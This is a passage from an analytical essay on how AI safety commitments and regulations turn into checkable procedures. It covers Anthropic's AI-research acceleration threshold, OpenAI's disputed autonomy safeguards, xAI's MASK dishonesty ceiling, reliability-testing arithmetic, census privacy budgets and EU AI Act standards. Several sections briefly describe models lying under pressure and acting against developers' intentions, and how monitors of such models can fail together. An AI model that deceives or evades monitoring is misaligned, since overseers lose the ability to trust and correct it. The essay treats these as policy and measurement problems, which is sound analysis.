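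To apply the word "expect", the tester needs to know whose expectation counts, which future models it concerns, how soon the doubling must come and how probable it must be, but the definition doesn't settle any of these. Measuring current models can't show that the threshold hasn't been met, because a company that measures a factor of 1.3 today may still expect 2 next spring. Waiting doesn't help much either, because the company's expectation may have been reasonable when formed even if progress never doubles.

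Anthropic still had a good reason to base the threshold on what it expects. The threshold is meant to get safeguards in place before progress gets out of control. A rule that says "act before the doubling" would require knowing the future, like Pnueli's rule about requests and grants, and a rule based only on observation would take effect too late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces Anthropic's admissions on this point through the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. The company can form an expectation in time to follow the rule, but outsiders can't check the result.

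### November 2026

Within a few weeks, several people gave different answers on whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold. Zinner quotes the company's own documents. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For the first, METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate and the uncertainty around it. Cotra, a METR employee who had not worked on the reports or seen the confidential version, gave a personal view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

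| Date in 2026 | Who | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, risk report | AI had accelerated progress "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | Anthropic, first amended filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, assessment | Progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 |
| 5 November | METR, review | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July |
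| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic, system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic, second amended filing | The company had met the threshold |

As Zinner points out, the statements in the last two rows can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. The system card concerned one model. In the filing, Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and expressly not on what it had observed from current models.

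The other rows show that measurement could settle little, because the range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side of the threshold of 2. METR also calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97. A reader who had seen "less than a factor of 2" would hardly have guessed that it was so close to 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the private version said it was plausible that the true factor was above 2. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

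METR's factor of two may also differ from the policy's. METR compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy covers capabilities as a whole, and its baseline is the fastest extended progress made without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping significantly in 2025, the right baseline would be earlier and probably slower, so the measured acceleration would be larger.

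Outsiders can argue about these figures, but they have much less information about the decision of 10 November. Zinner notes that the filing leaves out which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them from the public report, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. So a company whose safety policy depends on its expectations has a safety reason to keep them secret. A drafter could have found this conflict between openness and security in advance by asking who would check the forecast and what they would need to see.

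### After the threshold

Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to take several measures if this threshold is crossed, but it doesn't have to pause. It will log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will fund ambitious security research, examine its models' tendencies systematically, and try to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes. It will also publish risk reports on its progress, with external review.

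Nine months after Anthropic removed the severe consequences, it declared, based on a forecast, that it had met its most serious threshold. Karnofsky could cite this as evidence that he was right about distorted judgement, and his critics could cite it as evidence that the threshold no longer constrains anything. Both could be right, and the declaration alone is not enough to tell to what extent each is. It also appeared in a share prospectus, where a company has legal reasons to disclose risks whatever its safety policy contains.

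A conditional pause remains in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay will last until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety measures, again delaying if necessary. Anthropic intends the AI research threshold to reflect what it means by "highly capable", so these promises may soon matter.

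They make the agent's goal depend on something it can't monitor, which is one of the defects Letier and van Lamsweerde list. Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors have in their data centres, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to determine whether either situation applies. The old pause depended on a fact about Anthropic's own model that was hard to measure, whereas the new one depends on facts about other companies' models, which those companies have good reasons to hide. Unlike the old rule, the new one also lets Anthropic carry on by default, since it has no duty to delay without clear evidence.

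### A second condition at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure, with capability levels called High and Critical. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required safeguards at that level against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and accused OpenAI of omitting them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods.

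If OpenAI is right about the wording, the defect was an ambiguity that directly affected what the company had to build. OpenAI broke its own rule on the Midas Project's reading, but complied on its own reading as long as the model lacked that autonomy. The company should have discovered this before the release. The compliance procedure would have needed a line stating when the safeguards apply, and two people drafting it separately might well have written different lines. A company that settles the meaning of its rule only after a critic complains will have trouble convincing anyone that it didn't pick the reading that suited it.

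OpenAI's reading also requires a second test, which has to specify how many hours of unsupervised work count as long-range, on what tasks and with what success rate. Until a robust test exists, testers have to rely on proxies such as performance on long programming tasks. It then matters a great deal whether a company has to show that its model is autonomous or that it isn't. Under a rule like Anthropic's of October 2024, a company that couldn't show that its model lacked autonomy would have to add the safeguards. If a company had to add them only after showing that its model was autonomous, one with weaker tests would be less likely to have to add them.

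### A threshold that is easy to apply

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, avoided these difficulties in the risk management framework it published in August 2025. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, it set a ceiling on dishonesty, measured by a benchmark called MASK. The benchmark first establishes what a model believes by asking it neutrally. It then puts the model under pressure to say something else, and counts how often the model contradicts its own belief. xAI's criterion for deployment was a dishonesty rate below 50%.

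A test plan for this takes a few minutes to write. The tester runs the benchmark, divides one number by another and checks whether the result is below 0.5. The test has no zone of ambiguity and doesn't require a forecast or a decision about who counts as an insider.

However, a model that lied in 49% of these cases would pass, and nothing connects the 50% threshold to an acceptable level of risk. The benchmark also has poor content validity, in Jacobs and Wallach's terms, because it covers only a small part of what people fear about losing control of AI. A model could be honest under questioning and still take dangerous actions that nobody asked it about.

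This complicates the claim that drafting exposes incoherence. Anthropic tried to measure something close to what it cared about, and spent three years finding ambiguities and obstacles. xAI chose a number that any engineer could compute, so an engineer drafting its procedure would have met no obstacles. If a procedure is easy to draft, the requirement may be coherent, or somebody may have already replaced it with a proxy.

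### Twelve frameworks compared

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria taken largely from older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, and few searched systematically for unidentified risks.

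These are gaps, and a framework with enough gaps can't contradict itself. A company that never states a maximum acceptable level of risk will not discover that its safeguards fail to keep risk below it. SaferAI's assessment predates version 3.0 of the RSP, in which Anthropic withdrew one of the few general commitments to pause that any company had made.

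## Budgets for risk, testing and safety work

A company that sets a limit on risk has a budget to divide, and requirements that each seem acceptable alone may together allow more risk than the budget permits.

Suppose the leaked-key company has staff for 200 hours of safety work a week and adopts three rules. They require a reviewer on duty around the clock (168 hours), rechecks of a sample of approvals (30 hours) and rehearsals of the response to a leak (25 hours). Any two of the rules fit into 200 hours, but all three need 223. A search for clashing pairs of rules, such as VeriSpec's, would miss this conflict.

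The requirement is infeasible with the current staff but not contradictory, because the company can hire someone. The reviewer on duty could also do the rechecking on quiet nights, which would reduce the total to 193 hours. The original total exceeded the budget because the calculation assumed that no hour could count toward both tasks.

A budget can contain a strict contradiction when the shares themselves are requirements. Suppose a laboratory promises at least a third of its research budget to safety, at least half to new capabilities and at least a quarter to products. These shares add up to about 108%, so the laboratory cannot keep all three promises unless some work counts under two headings. The conflict is obvious once someone adds up the figures, but it may go unnoticed if different executives made the promises in different years.

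### Three million clean sessions

Testing has a budget too, and simple arithmetic determines how much a requirement will cost to check. Suppose the company requires that its coding agent publish a key in fewer than one session in a million. Let p be the chance of a failure in one session, and assume that it is the same in every session and that sessions don't affect each other. The chance of n sessions without a failure is then:

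(1 − p)ⁿ

If the company sees no failures, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that p is below one in a million, the company needs about three million sessions without a failure. If it sees one failure, it needs about 4.7 million sessions in all.

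The test is stricter than the requirement. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in a million sessions has only a 5% chance of completing three million without a failure. An agent that is ten times as reliable still fails the test about a quarter of the time. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build an agent much more reliable than its own rule requires.

Three million automated sessions at 10 cents each would cost $300,000, which a large developer can afford. Checking the results is harder. If an automatic checker notices only half of the failures, the developer needs six million sessions to support the same claim. The sessions must also resemble real use, and people who deliberately try to make an agent misbehave are not a random sample of its users. If the developer changes the model, it can't simply apply the old version's failure-free results to the new one.

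### A billion hours

This problem is extreme for civil airliners, which are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion test hours without such a failure to show that an airliner meets this requirement. That would take about 340,000 years with one test system.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a stricter requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but they note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten.

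Engineers have looked for shortcuts, such as finding and fixing faults and then extrapolating from the improvement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system whose estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units during testing. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much total testing. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each later fix takes more testing and improves reliability less.

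Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli point out that showing that shared failures are rare enough requires the same impossibly long test. An AI company that multiplies the error rates of three monitors built on similar models is also assuming that their failures are independent.

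Prior knowledge helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for some period without failure should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of testing must have more or less expected them before the testing began.

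Systems that act rarely are an exception. Testing time depends on the number of decisions, and testers can run through those quickly if the real system makes few of them. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that handles one input a month needs only 16 days of testing, at a tenth of a second per test. A procedure for leaked keys might be used almost as rarely if keys seldom leak. The exception doesn't cover flight control systems, which handle ten or more inputs every second.

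### When unverifiable becomes impossible

The billion-hour requirement can't be verified by testing, but it isn't contradictory or unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of a single such failure in 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a regulator could hardly set a much weaker requirement. A system may well meet the requirement, but nobody would know until it had been in service for decades.

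Suppose the regulator adds that a manufacturer must prove the failure rate by testing before the aircraft carries passengers. The manufacturer can still obey both rules by never carrying passengers, but it also has an unwritten requirement to have the aircraft in service within about a decade. Proving the failure rate with ten test aircraft takes 34,000 years. If the test fleet is fixed at that size, the three requirements together are contradictory.

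Dropping any one of the three would help. Butler and Finelli call the situation "a terrible bind" and see two ways out: accept a lower reliability requirement, or give up on proving it by experiment. Regulators have tried both. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation software standard deliberately omitted a numerical limit on errors because no available method could show that a product met one. It called for good development practice instead. British nuclear guidelines barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, a claim that about 30,000 failure-free tests could support. Plant designers had to use separate equipment to provide the rest of the plant's safety.

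IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, comes closer to keeping every requirement. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard's software part highly recommends statistical testing at the top safety level, while another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The two parts don't contradict each other, because a company may decline a recommendation. If a regulator made the testing compulsory as proof of that reliability, manufacturers would face the problem Butler and Finelli described.

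### Dividing a tolerable total

The figure of one in a billion came from a budget. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed systems a total of one accident per ten million hours. To divide this total, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 systems-related failure conditions that would be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

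10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Suppose engineers on a modern aircraft find 150 such conditions and show that each has a probability of 0.8 × 10⁻⁹. Every condition passes, but the total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 20% over budget.

These rules don't contradict each other, because each share is a ceiling and a design that stays well below every ceiling can also stay within the total. Their defect is that meeting the 150 individual limits doesn't guarantee meeting the overall one. If shares are minimums and add up to more than the total, as in the laboratory's 108%, no plan can work. And if 0.8 × 10⁻⁹ is the best that engineers can achieve for each condition, the overall limit is infeasible with current techniques.

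Officials knew the division was rough. *AMJ 25.1309*, the European counterpart of the American guidance, calls the figure of 100 conditions an arbitrary assumption and says nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the overall target until someone has analysed all its systems together. Dividing the target equally let engineers skip that analysis, but only that analysis would show whether the total risk exceeded the target.

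The FAA doesn't rely on the arithmetic alone. Its guidance states the probabilities are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting the number isn't enough if experience indicates the failure can occur. The British officials also held that no single failure should lead to catastrophe, however improbable. The FAA has kept the old figures because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have had an acceptable record, but AI developers have no comparable record to rely on.

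### AI companies without a total

Most AI companies begin with capability thresholds, whereas the aviation officials began with a tolerable amount of harm. The alternative to a capability threshold is a risk threshold, which directly limits the probability of a given harm. For example, it might require that a model raise the chance of criminals causing $1 billion of damage by no more than one percentage point. Risk is closer to what people care about, but much harder to measure. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* proposes combining the two. A company would first set a numerical risk tolerance, then use scenarios with estimated probabilities and severities to work out which safeguards each level of capability requires.

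The idea of a measurable limit on risk has advanced further in regulation than in company practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice, whose signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". Yet *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reports the views of 166 experts, says it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 3% for defining its risk tolerance. In its policy, that company referred to "severe harm" without defining it and promised to reduce risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level.

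A company can set a limit for each risk and still have no limit for the total. The Code asks for a threshold for each identified risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that company policies mostly accept or reject risks one at a time, and that criteria for the combined risk are often missing or implicit. Risks are hard to add up when one is a cyberattack whose damage can be measured in dollars and another is discrimination or a loss of trust. It also isn't settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

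Some companies measure only the risk a new model adds to what already exists, often by comparing it with competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each release may be 5% riskier than the best model already on the market, the risk can double in about fifteen releases even though every company has kept to its rule. The aircraft example has the same kind of gap, but here the shares are spread over time and across competitors.

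Better estimates are coming for at least some risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a recent method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how much AI helps with each, and combines the estimates. Researchers have applied it to nine cybersecurity scenarios. For rare catastrophes, there is little or no history to calibrate such a model, and testing can't provide the missing data. Confirming Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one large catastrophe in ten million years would take 30 million years of operation without one.

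### The census privacy budget

The US Census Bureau had to set a budget of this kind in public. One law forbids it to publish data that would identify a person, and another requires it to give the states population counts detailed enough to draw voting districts. In earlier censuses, it dealt with both duties partly by swapping some households between areas before publishing its tables, and it kept the swapping rate secret.

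Before the 2020 census, the Bureau's researchers attacked their own published tables from 2010. They reconstructed a record for every resident, matched these records against commercial data, and correctly identified about 17% of the population. The Bureau then switched to differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each count and limits how much the results can reveal about anyone. In its simplest form, the limit applies to any two versions of the data that differ in one person's answers, and to any set of results S:

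P(S from version 1) ≤ e^ε × P(S from version 2)

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget. If ε is close to zero, the results would be almost equally likely whatever any one person had answered, so they reveal very little about that person. A larger ε allows more accurate counts but weakens privacy.

The budget covers everything the Bureau publishes, because the epsilons of separate tables add up. In the simplest scheme, a count with a budget of ε needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε people. With a budget of 1, a single count will typically be off by one or two. If that budget has to cover 100 counts that all include the same person, each gets 0.01, and the standard deviation grows to about 140 people, which makes the counts useless for a city block with 30 residents. Users can reasonably ask for any one of these counts to be accurate to within one or two people,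 but the Bureau can't publish all 100 that accurately on a total privacy budget of 1.

The Bureau released several sets of trial data before it settled on a figure for the redistricting counts:

| Data | ε for people | ε for housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, October 2019 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Trials, 2020 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Trial, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final choice, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

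Data users' complaints explain much of the rise. Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, found that the April trial data undercounted racially mixed areas and would prevent map drawers from meeting the usual standard of equal population. Native American tribes worried about errors in the counts for small reservations. Alabama sued, but a federal court declined to stop the Bureau. Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, argued that the Bureau was reading the confidentiality law far more strictly than before, and that many matches in its reconstruction were due to chance.

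People who care most about privacy had the opposite complaint. With an ε of 17.14, a result can be up to about 28 million times as likely under one version of a person's answers as under another. That is a worst case, and the real protection is probably much better, but the guarantee is very weak.

Whether the two duties conflict depends on how strictly they are read. The Bureau can't comply if every block count must be exact and nobody may learn anything about anyone. But neither law is that strict, and the Bureau could satisfy looser versions of both. The laws leave open how much accuracy and privacy are enough.

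The tension between accuracy and privacy existed before the budget. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved that publishing too many statistics too accurately lets outsiders reconstruct the underlying data. For decades, the Bureau had quietly resolved the tension by swapping households, which also gave up accuracy for privacy, and users couldn't object to the swapping rate because it was secret. Once the Bureau had to publish a number, demographers, states and tribes could argue about it, which is good evidence for the value of drafting. Neither law determined the number, so a committee of officials had to choose it.

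### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Ten months later, after the team's leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded it.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from unnamed sources that the team never received the promised share. According to Quartz's summary, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

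The pledge sounds precise, but anyone drawing up the allocation would have had to choose between very different amounts. Suppose that a company has 100 units of chips in July 2023 and that its stock triples every year. Over four years it has 4,000 unit-years of computing to hand out:

| Reading of the pledge | Units in each of the four years | Share of four years' computing |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever the company has | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 20% |
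| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, for all four years | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2% |
| A fifth of one year's use of those chips, spread over four years | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.5% |

The words "to date" rule out the most generous reading, which is probably the one most of the public remembers. On the narrowest reading, the team would be due 5% of the company's chips at the start. Ten months later it would be due only about 2%, which isn't far from the reported share, because the company had more chips by then. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team very little at first and caught up in 2027.

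The reported refusals still don't look like good faith, and disbanding the team ended any chance of catching up. But the flaw in the pledge was ambiguity rather than contradiction, because OpenAI owned or rented the chips and could have given them to the team, even though it had other uses for them. A one-page schedule showing which chips the team would get, and from what month, would have made the meaning clear before anyone relied on the pledge.

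### A third of the research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Companies would find this expensive, but compliance would be easy to check once everyone agrees which spending counts.

The hard part is agreeing on what counts as safety work. Suppose a company has 900 researchers. Twenty study how to control future systems, 60 test models for dangerous abilities, and 250 train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Safety's share is 2% if only the first group counts, 9% if the testers also count, and 37% if all three groups do. The company can therefore meet the one-third target by choosing the broadest definition, without reassigning any researchers or starting any projects.

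In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined how to distinguish progress on safety from general progress in capability. They combined many models' results on general benchmarks into one capability score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, including a popular test of truthfulness. A developer could therefore present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. The results also depended on the choice of measure. For example, one common score for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy rose with general capability, while another mostly didn't. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety research aim for improvements that greater capability doesn't bring anyway.

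Applying this to a budget would exclude much of the 250 trainers' work, which may be too strict. A model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as dangerous, so some real safety gains will always come with capability. A correlation across models can't show what caused the gain either, since the developers of the most capable models may also have worked hardest on safety.

An auditor would do better to ask whether the company would have done the work anyway to sell its product, because a minimum share is meant to pay for work that the market doesn't. But only insiders can answer with much confidence, and their target gives them a reason to say no. Work that serves both safety and the product is also the easiest to count twice. The laboratory that promised 108% of its budget could keep all three promises by listing its instruction training under both safety and products.

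## Compliance procedures in standards and law

A company that writes its own safety target can choose definitions that make the target easy to meet. When the requirement is a law, others share the work of turning it into a procedure. A legislature passes a statute, a committee writes a technical standard, a company or an outside assessor checks a product, and an auditor or regulator checks the company. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) compares this work to requirements engineering.

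The engineer in the leaked-key story could ask her own board to change R1, but in law the person who notices a contradiction often works several steps away from anyone who can remove it.

### From statute to inspection

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or control medical devices. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. As the Commission explains, a product that follows such a standard has a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that thinks the product breaks the law has to prove it. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show that they comply.

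| Step | Who does the work | Who might notice a clash | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The Commission, Parliament and Council | Officials, lobbyists and scholars who think through how to comply | Parliament and Council, by amending the Act |
| Harmonised standard | A committee of experts | Experts looking for a workable test | The committee, if the clash is only in the standard |
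| Conformity assessment | The provider, or an outside assessor for some products | Whoever has to complete the file | Neither, though both can pick a convenient reading |
| Enforcement | National authorities and courts | An inspector, or a company contesting a fine | Courts, by interpreting the text or occasionally striking it down |

An assessor who finds a clash may not know where to report it. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) finds it unclear whether problems in one industry will reach EU level through that industry's coordination group or through the national AI authorities.

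### "Free of errors and complete"

The Commission's 2021 draft of Article 10 required the data sets used for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". A small set of carefully checked records might meet this requirement, so it isn't contradictory. But suppose a company has ten million labelled images and 1% of the labels are wrong. A check that catches 99% of the errors leaves 1,000, and a second, equally good check leaves about 10. The company still can't show that none remain. The requirement was therefore infeasible for large data sets, and probably unverifiable too. "Complete" was also ambiguous, because a data set can only be complete for some purpose, and the clause didn't specify one.

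The final version of Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. This makes compliance possible but harder to judge. A single wrong label was a failure under the draft, whereas an inspector applying the final text has to decide whether the company could have done better, with no stated limit on cost. Article 10 also lists practices that are easier to inspect, such as recording where the data came from and how the company prepared them. A company may well end up proving that it followed a careful process rather than that its data are good.

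Anyone who had worked with a large data set could have found the original defect on first reading, without drafting a procedure.

### Testing for bias without the data

Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, explains why this is difficult, using a fictional example based on a real Dutch case. A government agency pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. Its AI system looks for fraud using each student's type of education, age and distance from the parental home. None of these factors mentions ethnicity, but any of them might act as a stand-in for it. A test plan could have four steps:

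1. Record the ethnicity of the students the system has assessed.
2. Measure how well the three factors, separately and together, predict ethnicity.
3. Compare how often the system flags students in each group.
4. Decide whether any difference amounts to unlawful discrimination.

The agency gets stuck at step 1, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans the use of data about ethnicity. Explicit consent is an exception, but organisations often can't obtain valid consent. For example, a student who depends on the grant may not feel free to refuse. Most of the other relevant exceptions need a specific EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law that allowed the use of such data to correct bias. The ban covers four of the six characteristics that EU discrimination directives protect (disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation),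 but not age or gender. The organisation that audited the real Dutch system had no data on protected groups, so it tested for bias against other groups.

The ban on discrimination and the ban on collecting data on ethnicity don't conflict by themselves. An agency whose system happens to be fair obeys both, although it can't show this. Replacing "do not discriminate" with "test for discrimination" creates the conflict, because an agency that can't get valid consent to collect the data then has no lawful way to test for ethnic bias. It could still avoid the conflict by not using the system.

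The Commission's drafters anticipated this problem and included an exception in their 2021 draft. Žliobaitė and Custers had already argued in 2016 that avoiding discrimination might require sensitive data. In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) then asked whether the GDPR needed a new exception. The main advantage of such an exception is that organisations could test their systems for discrimination. The main worry is that many more organisations would then hold lists of people's ethnicity or religion, which a thief or a hostile government could misuse.

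The final Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary, subject to safeguards. The exception didn't cover a bank that only used someone else's system, because the bank was a "deployer", not a provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put the exception in its own article, Article 4a. The Commission had proposed extending it to providers and deployers of all AI systems. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies replied in January 2026 that such use should stay strictly necessary and clearly limited.

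For providers of high-risk systems, *Art. 4a* of the EU AI Act keeps the words "strictly necessary" and also requires that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. This second condition could make a compliance procedure circular. A company would normally test synthetic ethnicity labels by comparing them with real ones, but it may not collect real ones until it has shown that synthetic ones are inadequate. Van Bekkum similarly argues that researchers who say they can correct bias using only proxies for ethnicity probably need real data to check the proxies. A company might avoid the problem by relying on published research, but someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

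### A late committee

The Commission asked for the AI Act's harmonised standards in May 2023. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is developing most of them. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) describes a committee of more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, working on about 35 standards. The original deadline of April 2025 gave the committee 23 months, but such standards take a median of 28.5. By early 2025 it expected to vote on its risk management standard on 30 September 2026, about eight weeks after many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. Companies could legally comply without the standard, but they would have to guess what inspectors would accept.

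Human oversight has been one of the hard subjects. Kilian and colleagues write that the committee needs requirements that let people intervene in a factory without making production inefficient, and that also work for financial systems that act faster than people can react. This closely resembles the leaked-key problem. Whether these needs conflict depends on what counts as oversight. A fast trading system can comply if a person may set limits in advance and review the results later, but not if a person must approve each trade. So the committee has to settle the question that the drafters of R1 left open.

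Existing standards are only partly useful. The international standard on AI risk management covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Logging requirements have to suit both trading systems that act within milliseconds and much slower applications. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) points out that shared methods for evaluating AI are also still emerging.

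The Commission's research centre asked for a small number of requirements that apply across all sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) interprets this as a demand for standards that are both generic and sensitive to context, "a hardly feasible ambition". But a standard can meet both demands by requiring every provider to choose a robustness threshold that suits its product and to justify the choice. An inspector still can't tell from such a standard whether the chosen threshold is high enough.

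According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), standards bodies typically avoid hard normative questions. For example, setting a cancer-screening tool to miss fewer tumours also makes it raise more false alarms, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra tumour found. If legislators leave that choice to the committee and the committee leaves it to the provider, a product team will make it, perhaps without realising that it is a political question.

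The committee's composition has also caused disputes. Kilian and colleagues report that large companies dominate the standards committees and that American technology and consulting firms are often in the majority. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated arguments about working methods and who may take part. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that reliance on standards could shift regulatory power to private actors. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

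Whether standards are free to read also affects who can find mistakes in them. At the usual price of €100 to €300 each, all 35 standards would cost €3,500 to €10,500. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and must be free to read. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, then sued the European Commission to protect their copyright.

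If a committee is late, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, unless it expects the committee to finish first. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission now wants clearer deadlines and clearer rules for this fallback, and hopes to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four.

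Legislators solved the AI Act's immediate problem with the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that this delayed the Act's excessive demands without changing them. She is right that postponing a duty nobody knows how to check doesn't help unless someone develops a method in the meantime. But the delay does help a company that knows what to do and needs another year to do it.

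### What companies reported

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The complaints describe several different defects:

| Complaint | Defect |
|---|---|
| A healthcare company knew which rules covered its imaging tool, but not how they applied once the tool also processed language | Ambiguity |
| A manufacturer could document its development process, but didn't know which ways of validating performance were acceptable | Gap in the available guidance |
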